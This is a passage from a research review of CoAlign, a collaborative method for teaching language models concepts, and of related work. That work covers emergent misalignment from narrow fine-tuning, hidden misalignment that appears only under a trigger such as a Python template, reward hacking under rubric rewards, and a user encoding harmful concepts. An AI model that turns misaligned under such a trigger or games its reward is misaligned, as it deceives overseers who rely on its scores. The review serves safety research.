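In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach the narrow task equally well without the side effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice while varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the training steps are at each stage. The schedules shrank the steps smoothly, restarted them, or cycled them up and down.

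They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. The largest gap in behaviour between such runs was small and shrank as they used more evaluation questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. They tested schedules on only one model and one dataset, so another method might still work. Across their wider set of models and datasets, misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell.

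*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as contested. Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already in the model. Others point to the intent or context implied by the training data, or to the training process itself. These explanations are hard to compare because each rests on a different mix of models, data and training set-ups. Li and colleagues argue against the persona explanation because harmfulness did not consistently fall with distance in models that they only prompted to act evil.

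To make results comparable, Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. Their score is the rise in a behaviour's rate divided by the largest possible rise. For example, a model that goes from 10% to 40% scores 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33.

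The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's score may partly reflect a general loss of ability, since the model also lost 6.7 points on ability tests. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because the fine-tuning method could not reach most of the layers in which the model combines information from different tokens, so its result doesn't show that newer models are immune. Each combination also had only one training run.

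Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on correct or harmless answers to the same prompts for 12 of the datasets, and the scores were close to zero. This is reassuring for CoAlign, whose users normally teach behaviour that they want. But the tests covered only harmful behaviours, so they could not detect other changes, such as a shift in a model's sentiment labels. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

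### Editing a single fact

The smallest possible lesson is one fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that a model will, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They found that the other methods they tested learned the exact statement but failed on paraphrases of it, gave the new answer for unrelated subjects too, or did both. Users face the same failures, overfitting and shortcuts, when they add examples of a concept.

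An edit can also be too local. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also say that it is in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits carry over to related facts like this and found that the leading methods often failed. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A good edit should change everything that follows from the new fact and nothing else, so "staying local" is not quite the right aim.

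Side effects also accumulate. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME and a related method to one fact after another. The models lost earlier edits and general abilities, gradually at first and then abruptly. CoAlign's users also add concepts one after another, but the global model keeps training on everyone's examples, which should slow the forgetting.

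### Replaying old data

The usual way to keep a change within its intended scope is to mix the new examples with old ones, as AdaTest and CoAlign do. This method, called replay, requires access to the old data and more computing time at every update. It can also hide a side effect instead of removing it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the usual questions, both normally and with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template like those in the training data.

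| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On normal questions, the mixtures seem to have almost solved the problem, even when only a tenth of the data was harmless. But mentioning the format brought it back. Training on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations gave the same pattern.

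Something similar happened when the old and new data looked alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

In one sense, CoAlign's users want this, since a lesson about religion should apply only to sentences about religion. But training determines which cue switches the behaviour on, and it can be the wrong cue, such as a Python template. Rerunning the loop for earlier concepts would reveal the problem only if the generator happened to write texts containing that cue.

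Choosing the old data carefully helps. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways of preventing the spread during fine-tuning. Mixing in random harmless examples, from 1% to 50% of the data, was only moderately effective and made the model's answers less coherent. They got better results by selecting the examples with the highest value of

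(L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε),

where L_al is the loss of a well-behaved model on the example, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very low values of L_al from dominating. They also removed refusals, which had scored highly but made the model less coherent. This selection gave the best results overall.

Khani and Ribeiro choose base examples in much the same way as Kaczér and colleagues, because both methods replay the data that best separates a good model from a damaged one. Khani and Ribeiro's method, CoAlign, compares the base model with the current global model, so it can react to damage that has already happened. Kaczér and colleagues use models that they misaligned beforehand on other datasets, so they can choose the examples before training starts, but they have to know what kind of damage to expect.

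Another option, which needs no old data, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the new model's predictions move away from the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues found that this prevented emergent misalignment but did poorly on an arithmetic task that required very different behaviour from the original model's. They compute the penalty on the new training examples themselves, which would be a serious drawback for CoAlign. If a user wanted "I'm Muslim" to change from negative to neutral, the penalty would discourage that change.

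### Routing inputs to a local model

The alternative is to leave the global model unchanged. A classifier, often called a gate, sends each input that belongs to a concept to that concept's local model, and all other inputs to the global model. CoAlign uses local models only to help with training, but in principle one could keep them for this purpose.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system of this kind, called SERAC. It stores each correction as text in a memory and never changes the original model's weights. For each new input, the gate estimates whether any stored correction applies. If one does, a smaller model reads the input together with that correction and gives the answer. SERAC did well on question answering, fact-checking and dialogue tasks, while each method that altered weights did badly on at least one of them.

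Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), who include Ribeiro and Lundberg, let users write the correction as a rule in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*. A rule might state that if a sentence only reports someone's religion, its label is neutral. The gate gives a probability g that the rule applies, and the final prediction is

g · (prediction using the rule) + (1 − g) · (original prediction).

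Suppose g, the weight on the rule's prediction, is 0.9, the rule makes "neutral" 80% likely, and the original model made it 20% likely. The final probability is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. One to seven rules raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on parts of a sentiment dataset, and matching that gain by fine-tuning could take as many as 100 labelled examples. The developers first have to train the model to follow rules, but they can use synthetic data to do it.

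Routing prevents a lesson from spreading through shared weights, but the gate then has to be very accurate. Suppose a concept covers 1% of inputs. The global model is wrong on 40% of those inputs and 5% of all others, while the local model is wrong on 5% of those inputs and 50% of all others. The gate sends the local model 95% of the concept's inputs and, by mistake, 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 inputs, routing removes about 33 errors inside the concept, but it also sends 99 unrelated inputs to the local model, which adds about 45 errors, so the system gets worse overall. If the gate misrouted only 0.1% of the other inputs, routing would add only 4 or 5 errors and the system would improve.

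The problem grows with the number of concepts. If 50 gates each wrongly caught 1% of ordinary inputs, and their mistakes were independent, about 40% of ordinary inputs would go to a local model by mistake. Each concept also adds a model or stored rule to maintain, and every input has to pass through the gates.

CoAlign already collects some of the data a gate would need. The texts that users reject are good examples of what the gate should pass to the global model, and they come from close to the boundary, where a gate is most likely to be wrong.

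A gate could still fail when concepts overlap. If it sends "I love Islam" to a religion model that has learned the shortcut, the answer will be wrong. A global model trained on both the religion and "love X" concepts might learn how to combine them.

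## What if the generator or the users fall short?

CoAlign can work only if the generator produces texts covering every part of a concept and the user knows the right label for each one. If either condition fails, the local model has the same gap or error, because it learns only from texts that the user has supplied or approved. The local and global models may then agree despite the problem, and the software gives no warning.

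### The generator's walk through a concept

Leaving steering aside, Khani and Ribeiro describe the search as a random walk. A seed goes into the prompt and the generator writes a new text. If the user accepts the text as part of the concept, it goes into the next prompt. Otherwise the generator tries again with the same prompt. This is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current prompt. When the prompt holds m examples, each accepted text replaces the oldest one.

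The walk samples the concept faithfully if, in the long run, it visits each text as often as the concept's distribution Pᵢ requires. Khani and Ribeiro give two main conditions for this in an appendix. The walk must be able to get from any text in the concept to any other, and every text x′ must satisfy

E[ P′(x′ | x) ] = Pᵢ(x′),

where the average is over random texts x from the concept, and P′(x′ | x) is the chance of stepping from x to x′. (A rejection counts as a step from x to itself.) In other words, if we start from a random text in the concept and take one step, the result must still be distributed like a random text from the concept.

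A language model doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half of the religion concept consists of statements about people, such as "Dana is Hindu", and half consists of notices, such as "The synagogue reopens in March". If the generator moves from a statement to a notice 1% of the time, and from a notice to a statement 9% of the time, the walk will end up spending 90% of its time on statements, since that is the share at which moves in the two directions balance. Ribeiro and Lundberg compare AdaTest's loop to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that also draw samples by proposing and accepting steps. But those methods use an acceptance rule that corrects for bias in the proposals, and a user who only decides whether a text belongs to the concept doesn't correct for that bias.

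CoAlign deliberately steers towards disagreements, so it doesn't need a faithful sample. It needs only connectivity, a weaker condition that requires a path with non-zero probability between any two texts in the concept.

Suppose a shop sells a hot sauce called Widowmaker and a camping stove called Inferno, and wants its sentiment model to learn that product names carry no sentiment. "I ordered two bottles of Widowmaker" is neutral, and so is "The Inferno arrived on Monday". If all the seeds are about the sauce, the generator will write about bottles and recipes. It may also make up other products, but the user will reject those because the shop doesn't sell them. The generator has no information about the stove, and can only reach it through examples that also belong to the concept.

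A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the two parts are connected and the walk would eventually cross from one to the other. But if each text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing, a walk of 300 texts has only about a 3% chance of reaching one about the stove. Many systems also exclude unlikely words at each step, which can reduce the chance to zero.

The user would see the process finish normally, with both models agreeing on every sentence about sauce. To catch the gap, someone has to test the global model on texts that didn't come from the generator, such as real customer messages or sentences by a colleague who hasn't seen the seeds. The shop could also take one seed from each line of its catalogue.

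### How narrow is the generator's output?

Even when a concept is connected, the generator may rarely produce examples from some parts of it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories Parikh could compare.

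The evidence from longer texts is disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the answers' similarity on a scale where unrelated answers get 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that answers to the same request are bound to resemble one another. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect.

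Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were also 36 other comparisons. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of word occurrences, compared with 25% in a much smaller collection of published poems. Yet every model rhymed thousands of different words, so the generator can produce variety even though it usually repeats the same few choices.

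Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, define a measure of diversity that shows what this does to coverage. If V is the set of valid texts and H is the entropy of the generator's output within that set, diversity is

e^H / |V|.

It equals 1 when the generator writes all valid texts equally often. Suppose a concept contains 100 kinds of sentence, and the generator writes one kind 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other 99. Then e^H is about 2.2, so the generator covers the concept only about as well as one that writes two kinds equally often. A sample of 300 texts has a 74% chance of missing any given rare kind.

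Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, is an imperfect fix. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that models don't reliably rank valid words above invalid ones, so a higher temperature also produces more nonsense for a CoAlign user to reject.

The rare cases may also be the ones that matter most. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports how well tests written by language models cover the inputs that often break programs. The tests covered about 93% of the true and false values they should have, but scored only 0.39 for empty inputs, 0.35 for null (missing) values and 0.24 for negative numbers. Those tests are for code, but a concept's boundary also consists of cases that ordinary examples don't suggest.

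The problem is probably smaller for CoAlign as Khani and Ribeiro built it than in these studies, which mostly repeat one fixed prompt, while CoAlign's prompts keep changing. Parikh also found that lightly trained assistants gave the most varied answers, and that teaching a model to follow instructions did more than any other training step to make its answers resemble other models' answers. The original GPT-3 had no such training. Rebuilding CoAlign with a current assistant might therefore produce better sentences but a narrower range of them.

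In Geng, Mohamed and colleagues' *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly rephrased or translated their own previous output. Some sequences settled into a few recurring sentences and others kept producing new ones, depending partly on the temperature and the starting sentence. Narrow data can still be useful. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that generated data matched or beat human-written data on some classification tasks, with gains of up to 15.4 F1 points.

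A user might notice the narrowness when the same names, openings and situations keep coming back. A second generator is a weak check, because it can be narrow in the same way. When Parikh's models avoided the most popular answer, they mostly chose the same runner-up. "Mustard", for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. According to *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), different models' outputs were about equally varied in meaning, and human-written data was more varied than any of them on average.

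Two other remedies look better. One is to ask the generator to rewrite real texts instead of inventing new ones. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) found that rewritten data was slightly more diverse than the original and far more diverse than freely generated conversations. The other is to ask for variety directly, which reliably increased it in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. With either remedy, the user still needs the fresh human-written cases to check whether a gap remains.

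### When users can't decide on a label

In CoAlign's pilot study, the disagreements moved towards cases that the users could not label. The user who taught a sentiment model about Islam started with simple sentences such as "Lewis is a terrorist" and ended with "Alice prays for ISIS" and "Lara, president of ISIS, said …". Another user, teaching a toxicity model about gender, ended with "Men have caused most of the wars". Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the models had learned the clear cases.

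That is a reasonable reading, because a search for disagreements should end at the boundary once the models have learned everything else. But the search would also end there if the concept had been vague from the start. The user had probably never thought about whether "religion does not connote sentiment" covers a terrorist group that claims a religion. Khani and Ribeiro's formal setup assumes that the user can label any text, so the pilot contradicts the setup even if it supports the method. I would call the pilot a success on the clear cases, provided the generator found them all, and evidence that the concept had no definite boundary.

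New cases can help separate the two. If the model handles the clear ones well and has trouble only with the borderline ones, the loop has worked.

The pseudo-code gives the user only two choices, to reject a text or to label it. A user who is unsure has to guess, and both models then train on the guess. One way to detect this is to mix old borderline texts with clear ones and have the user relabel them a week later. If the clear labels stay the same and the borderline ones change, the concept has no settled answer for the borderline texts, and their labels are mostly noise.

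*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaTest++, an extended version of AdaTest. It adds a third choice, "Not sure", and puts the texts marked this way in a separate folder so that the user can look at them together. Users can also request tests in their own words, use prompt templates based on the strategies of six experts, and see all the topics so far as a tree. One template asks for a list of the kinds of test within a subject, which may help with a narrow generator.

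Six practitioners then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each, three on a sentiment model and three on a question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures per minute and covered 26 topics. Earlier studies of AdaTest reported 0.6 to 2 failures per minute on simpler tasks, and this study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the additions make people faster.

Rastogi and colleagues conclude from the uncertain cases that the task itself was incompletely specified. Users couldn't decide whether the sentiment model was right to label "She is an illegal immigrant" negative, or a sentence about a single mother working to support her children positive. The researchers also saw confirmation bias. One user who suspected bias against Mormons asked only for biased sentences about them, without checking how the model handled unbiased ones. CoAlign's disagreement score offers some protection against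 confirmation bias because it doesn't depend on the user's theory of what is wrong.

### Using borderline cases to define a concept

Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, treat indecision as the normal starting point. Their system builds image classifiers for subjective concepts such as "healthy food". A language model first splits the concept into smaller ones, and the user decides which to include. The system then repeats three steps:

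1. It searches a collection of real images for borderline cases and shows the user a batch that share one ambiguity, such as salads with creamy dressing.
2. The user labels them and can explain why.
3. A language model drafts several new written definitions, and the system keeps the one that best fits all of the user's labels so far.

The definition is the prompt for the classifier, a model that reads both images and text. The user therefore gets a written rule that other people can read and dispute, rather than the set of labels a CoAlign user gets.

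Nine people took part in 18 sessions of about 90 minutes. Each person used Agile Deliberation for one concept, and searched for images and edited the definition by hand for the other. They then labelled 200 new images, and Wang and colleagues measured how well the classifier matched their labels.

| Concept and method | F1 from the short description | F1 after automatic expansion | F1 after the session |
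|---|---|---|---|
| "Paid to play" adverts, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| "Paid to play" adverts, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Agile Deliberation gained about 10 points on both concepts, while working by hand gained 8 points on one and lost 3 on the other. The comparison on healthy food means little, because the group working by hand happened to have a more conventional idea of it, which the classifier already matched well. Each row also averages only four or five people, since each method had nine sessions across the two concepts. The evidence that borderline cases help is encouraging but limited, and with a final F1 below 0.6, the classifier still makes many errors.

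Wang and colleagues also interviewed five professional content moderators, who said that finding borderline images was much harder than drafting a first definition. Some had asked language models for search queries, but the models' suggestions left out images that were cropped, blurred or partly hidden. A text generator may well leave out the typos and half-finished sentences of real messages in the same way.

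### Testers who write for another group

A user can also be confident and wrong, especially about other people. Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited 24 people without technical training, half progressive and half conservative, to test a toxicity model used in content moderation. The participants looked for acceptable political statements that the model marked as toxic, first for one side and then for the other, and had to role-play for the side they didn't belong to.

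Six more people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They approved statements by genuine members of their side twice as often as statements by people who were role-playing. Six judges is few, but the gap is large, and it appeared even though the testers had AdaTest's help for 10 of the 15 minutes they spent on each side.

The same thing could happen to a CoAlign user who teaches the religion concept on behalf of believers in another faith. The user may accept sentences that no believer would write and never think of ones that believers write every day, and would see no sign of either problem on the screen. To check for this, a few members of the group can write some sentences of their own and label a sample of the generated ones, without seeing the user's answers.

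### Users who disagree, and users who mean harm

A team that tracks opinions about policy may want "I oppose the Muslim ban" labelled negative, while a team that measures customers' moods may want it labelled neutral. CoAlign's formal setup assumes that such literal disagreements don't occur.

The two teams would keep seeing the same sentences. The global model can't match both local models, so whenever it satisfies one team, the check on the other team's concept fails and the software prompts for more labels. With interference, extra examples can eventually teach the global model a rule that suits both users, but no such rule exists here. A simple way to detect the conflict is to search the concepts' datasets for identical or nearly identical texts with different labels, and to have each owner label some of the other's examples before anyone trains on them.

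Khani and Ribeiro suggest discussion, voting or a model that reflects several perspectives, but they say they have no definitive solution. Voting would let the larger team overrule the smaller one whenever they disagreed. Separate models would satisfy both teams, but the gate would need to know which team was asking, because the text is the same for both.

Khani and Ribeiro write that CoAlign doesn't filter the values that people teach it, that someone could use it to encode harmful behaviour, and that they "currently have no safeguards" against this. A malicious user could teach a toxicity model that insults against one group are acceptable, and the generator and the local model would help to cover that concept as thoroughly as any other. The interference check would then protect it, because if a later user's correction weakened the harmful behaviour, the software would report a broken concept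 and prompt users for more examples.

Other users would notice a harmful concept only if their own concepts overlapped with it. Khani and Ribeiro hope that people will one day develop models together, as they do open source software or Wikipedia, but those projects rely heavily on people reviewing one another's changes. CoAlign could use a similar safeguard, in which someone other than a concept's owner reads its labels before they reach the global model. The team could also test the global model before and after adding each concept, using a set of human-written cases that no contributor can edit. That comparison would miss a harmful concept so narrow that none of the cases touched it, and then only the reviewer could catch it.

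## How does the idea carry over to today's language models?

Khani and Ribeiro tested CoAlign only on classifiers. The language models most people now use write text, and many also use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Khani and Ribeiro only briefly suggested how to adapt the method to such models. Other researchers have since built several of the parts this would need, mostly for other purposes.

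### What replaces the label

Suppose a shop wants its customer assistant never to promise a delivery date. When a customer asks when a stove will arrive, thousands of replies would be acceptable, so there is no single correct output f(x) for the models to match. Comparing the wording of two outputs doesn't help much. "Delivery times vary" and "I can't give you a date, sorry" are both fine but have no words in common. "It should come on Friday" and "It will come on Friday" differ by one word, but "will" makes a promise. A person or another model has to read the outputs and judge whether the difference matters, and that judgement can be wrong.

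The inputs change too. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a bank's agent that may raise a debit card's cash limit only if the customer has correctly given two of four personal details, and only once in 24 hours. The agent should therefore grant or refuse the same request depending on the conversation so far and the bank's records. The members of this concept are whole conversations, so CoAlign's generator would have to write conversations, and the user would have to read them.

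Sometimes the right behaviour is to ask a question. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who began vaguely ("I need something to keep him busy") but wanted something specific, such as a toy excavator. The model under test could ask questions before it committed to a task. Averaged over 14 models, the top guess among 15 candidates was correct 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. People reached 48%. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so these figures may understate what the models can do. Whether a reply is good can depend on what the user has yet to reveal, which a person labelling replies one at a time can't see.

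### A local judge for each concept

Khani and Ribeiro suggest building on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the original model trains to raise its score from the reward model. Normally one reward model covers everything. Khani and Ribeiro would instead give each concept its own local classifier, which learns from a user's judgments of only whether each output fits the concept. The global model would then train on the scores from all these classifiers.

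They don't say how to find disagreements in this version, but a natural way is to have the global model write several replies to a prompt and the local classifier score them. A disagreement is a reply that the global model readily writes and the classifier rejects. As before, the user's verdict corrects whichever model is wrong.

False agreement is more dangerous here than in the original method, where both models only assign labels and share an error by accident. Training the global model to raise the classifier's score will tend to move it towards any output that the classifier wrongly accepts. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

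Several recent training methods split the reward in a similar way, using a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the usual formula:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the output meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. (Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights, which the lower sum leaves out, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1.) As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose that giving the right dose of a medicine is worth 4 points, and three easy criteria, such as being polite, are worth 2 points each. An answer with the wrong dose that meets all the easy criteria scores 6 out of 10, the same as an answer with the right dose that meets only one of them.

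CoAlign's local classifiers would have the same problem if the global model trained on their average score. With 20 concepts of equal weight, an output that violated one would lose only 5% of the reward. One could instead group the essential concepts so that an output scores zero for the group unless it satisfies all of them.

A better judge doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on rubrics beat its starting version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared overall quality without one. The rubric rewarded complete answers but did too little to penalise long-winded, irrelevant or inaccurate ones. In CoAlign's terms, no one had supplied a concept for those failures, so no local model covered them.

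Two other projects use something like CoAlign's loop. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model's answers with both the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from a different model family. A widening gap between their scores is a sign of reward hacking. *MetaRubric* (2026) changes the rubric during training in response to the model's answers, much as CoAlign updates a local model. Both projects use other models for the work that CoAlign gives to the user.

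### Does a concept need examples at all?

Content moderation has another replacement for the local model. *CoPE* (2025) presents a classifier with 9 billion parameters that takes a written policy along with the content and checks whether the content breaks it. The same classifier can apply any number of policies, and a user can change a concept by editing its text, without labelling examples.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written policies with examples on posts from the social network Bluesky. Models received either Bluesky's full policy or ten past moderation decisions for each type of violation plus ten safe posts. The scores below are F1 on 1,000 random posts, using the kind of examples that worked best.

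| Model | Written policy | Example decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so each score depends on about 27 posts, and differences this small mean little. Cost separates the two approaches more clearly. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with examples, because it had to read them again for every post. (CoAlign avoids this cost by training on its examples.)

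The choice of examples mattered more. The models did best with typical violations and much worse with the past violations most similar to the post under review, which made them flag too many posts. This may be because the similar examples were all violations, while the safe posts came from verified organisations and were probably far from the boundary. A CoAlign user would have supplied safe posts that closely resemble violations.

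The specialised safety classifiers in this study did worse than general models. Llama Guard, which its developers trained on their own list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts, and 0.24 when it also received Bluesky's policy. The general model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, which can take any policy, scored 0.13, while its general counterpart scored 0.35. So a narrow classifier is not necessarily a reliable local judge, especially where violations are rare.

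The study also raises doubts about whether a person can settle every disagreement. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 labelled a post differently, they tended to justify their labels with different rules. Two of the researchers then chose the better decision in each case, but their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On ordinary posts, the team's kappa was 0.81.

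### Stress-testing a written specification

The largest search for disagreements so far uses no local model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs.

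Zhang and colleagues put more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then placed each model's answer on the scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of these numbers for whichever of the two values divides the models more. For example, if five models score 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, the standard deviation is about 0.5, while scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 give about 2. They counted 1.5 or more as high, and found strong divergence in over 70,000 cases.

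They then had three models judge, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. The next table compares 1,000 random requests with 1,000 on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

| Judges' verdict | Random requests | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some don't | 22.8% | 77.0% |
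| None complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row covers requests on which all five models broke the specification, which were 4.6 times as common here. It is the source of the study's headline result, that violations are 5 to 13 times as common when disagreement is high. When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much the models disagreed, the rate rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. If five different answers all fail, the specification may not allow any good one. For example, it required models both to assume good intentions and to avoid harm, so a model could break one rule or the other however it responded to a request for risky information with a legitimate use.

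The middle row is more relevant to CoAlign. In 77% of the high-disagreement cases, the judges thought that at least one model had found an acceptable answer and at least one had not. Many of these failures are probably ordinary errors, which labelled examples could correct. When all five models failed, more examples would not help until someone decides what the specification should require.

These verdicts are rough because the three judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42) and "ambiguous" verdicts counted as failures. Zhang and colleagues also note that Claude models did most of the scoring and that differences in training data could cause disagreement even if the specification were perfectly clear.

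CoAlign's local model represents one user, who can settle what the answer should be, so when it disagrees with the global model, one of the two has not yet learned the concept. None of the twelve global models represents a user, so disagreement among them shows only that training left the answer open, and a person must still find out why. However, nobody has to think of a concept or write any seeds for this kind of search, so it can find problems that no user would have brought to CoAlign.

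The search also misses mistakes that the models share, as expected from their correlated errors. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present any point of view on request. Their disagreement score was low because they all refused.

### Testing both sides of an agent's boundaries

*AdaT²* applies a similar idea to agents, such as an airline's booking assistant, that must follow a policy. Each condition in the policy divides requests into two groups that the agent must treat differently. AdaT² writes tests for the boundaries between these groups without seeing the policy.

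1. A language model holds 24 exploratory conversations with the agent.
2. Another model extracts statements from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class".
3. A generator writes a plain test for each of the highest-ranked statements.
4. The generator also combines statements with instructions such as "omit one required input", which can move a test to the other side of the boundary or to a new boundary. An algorithm learns which of 91 instructions tend to produce usable tests.

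Lin and colleagues tried this on airline, retail, telecom and banking agents. Between 63% and 83% of the tests were valid and checked for behaviour that the agent's own instructions, tools or documents define, compared with 48% to 68% for AgentEval, an earlier method. The transformed tests revealed 10 of the 12 real faults that a human expert confirmed in the original agents.

They then used the tests to check for regressions. In each of two domains, they made eight faulty copies of the agent, each with one passage of its policy rewritten, and looked for tests that the original agent passed and the copy failed. AdaT² detected all eight faults in the airline agent and four of eight in the retail agent, while AgentEval detected five and two. AdaT² had more than three times as many tests, which probably explains part of its lead. AgentEval also missed the four retail faults that AdaT² missed,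 including one in how the agent checks a customer's identity.

AdaT² is meant to test both sides of each boundary it finds, but it did so for only 7% to 21% of them. A test on one side can't show whether the agent distinguishes the two. For example, an agent that refuses every request to change cabins would pass the test for mixed cabins.

AdaT² also takes the expected behaviour from the agent's own replies, assuming the agent usually follows its policy. If the agent consistently misreads a rule, the tests will record the misreading as correct. CoAlign's local model learns from a user's labels, which offers some protection against this. Having a person confirm each extracted statement would give AdaT² similar protection, and this seems feasible with one or two hundred statements per agent.

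### What local examples could add to a written specification

The companies that train the leading models have moved towards explaining their principles. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles for Claude with a constitution that gives reasons, because it wants models to apply broad principles to new situations. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable. In October, OpenAI reorganised its specification around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the document and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it.

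CoAlign starts with labelled cases instead and doesn't record why a label is right. Reasons can cover situations that nobody has labelled, but they don't fix the exact boundary, and CoAlign is designed to find boundary cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

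Some evidence suggests that example cases help. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that training a model to reason from cases as well as written rules made it less harmful and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

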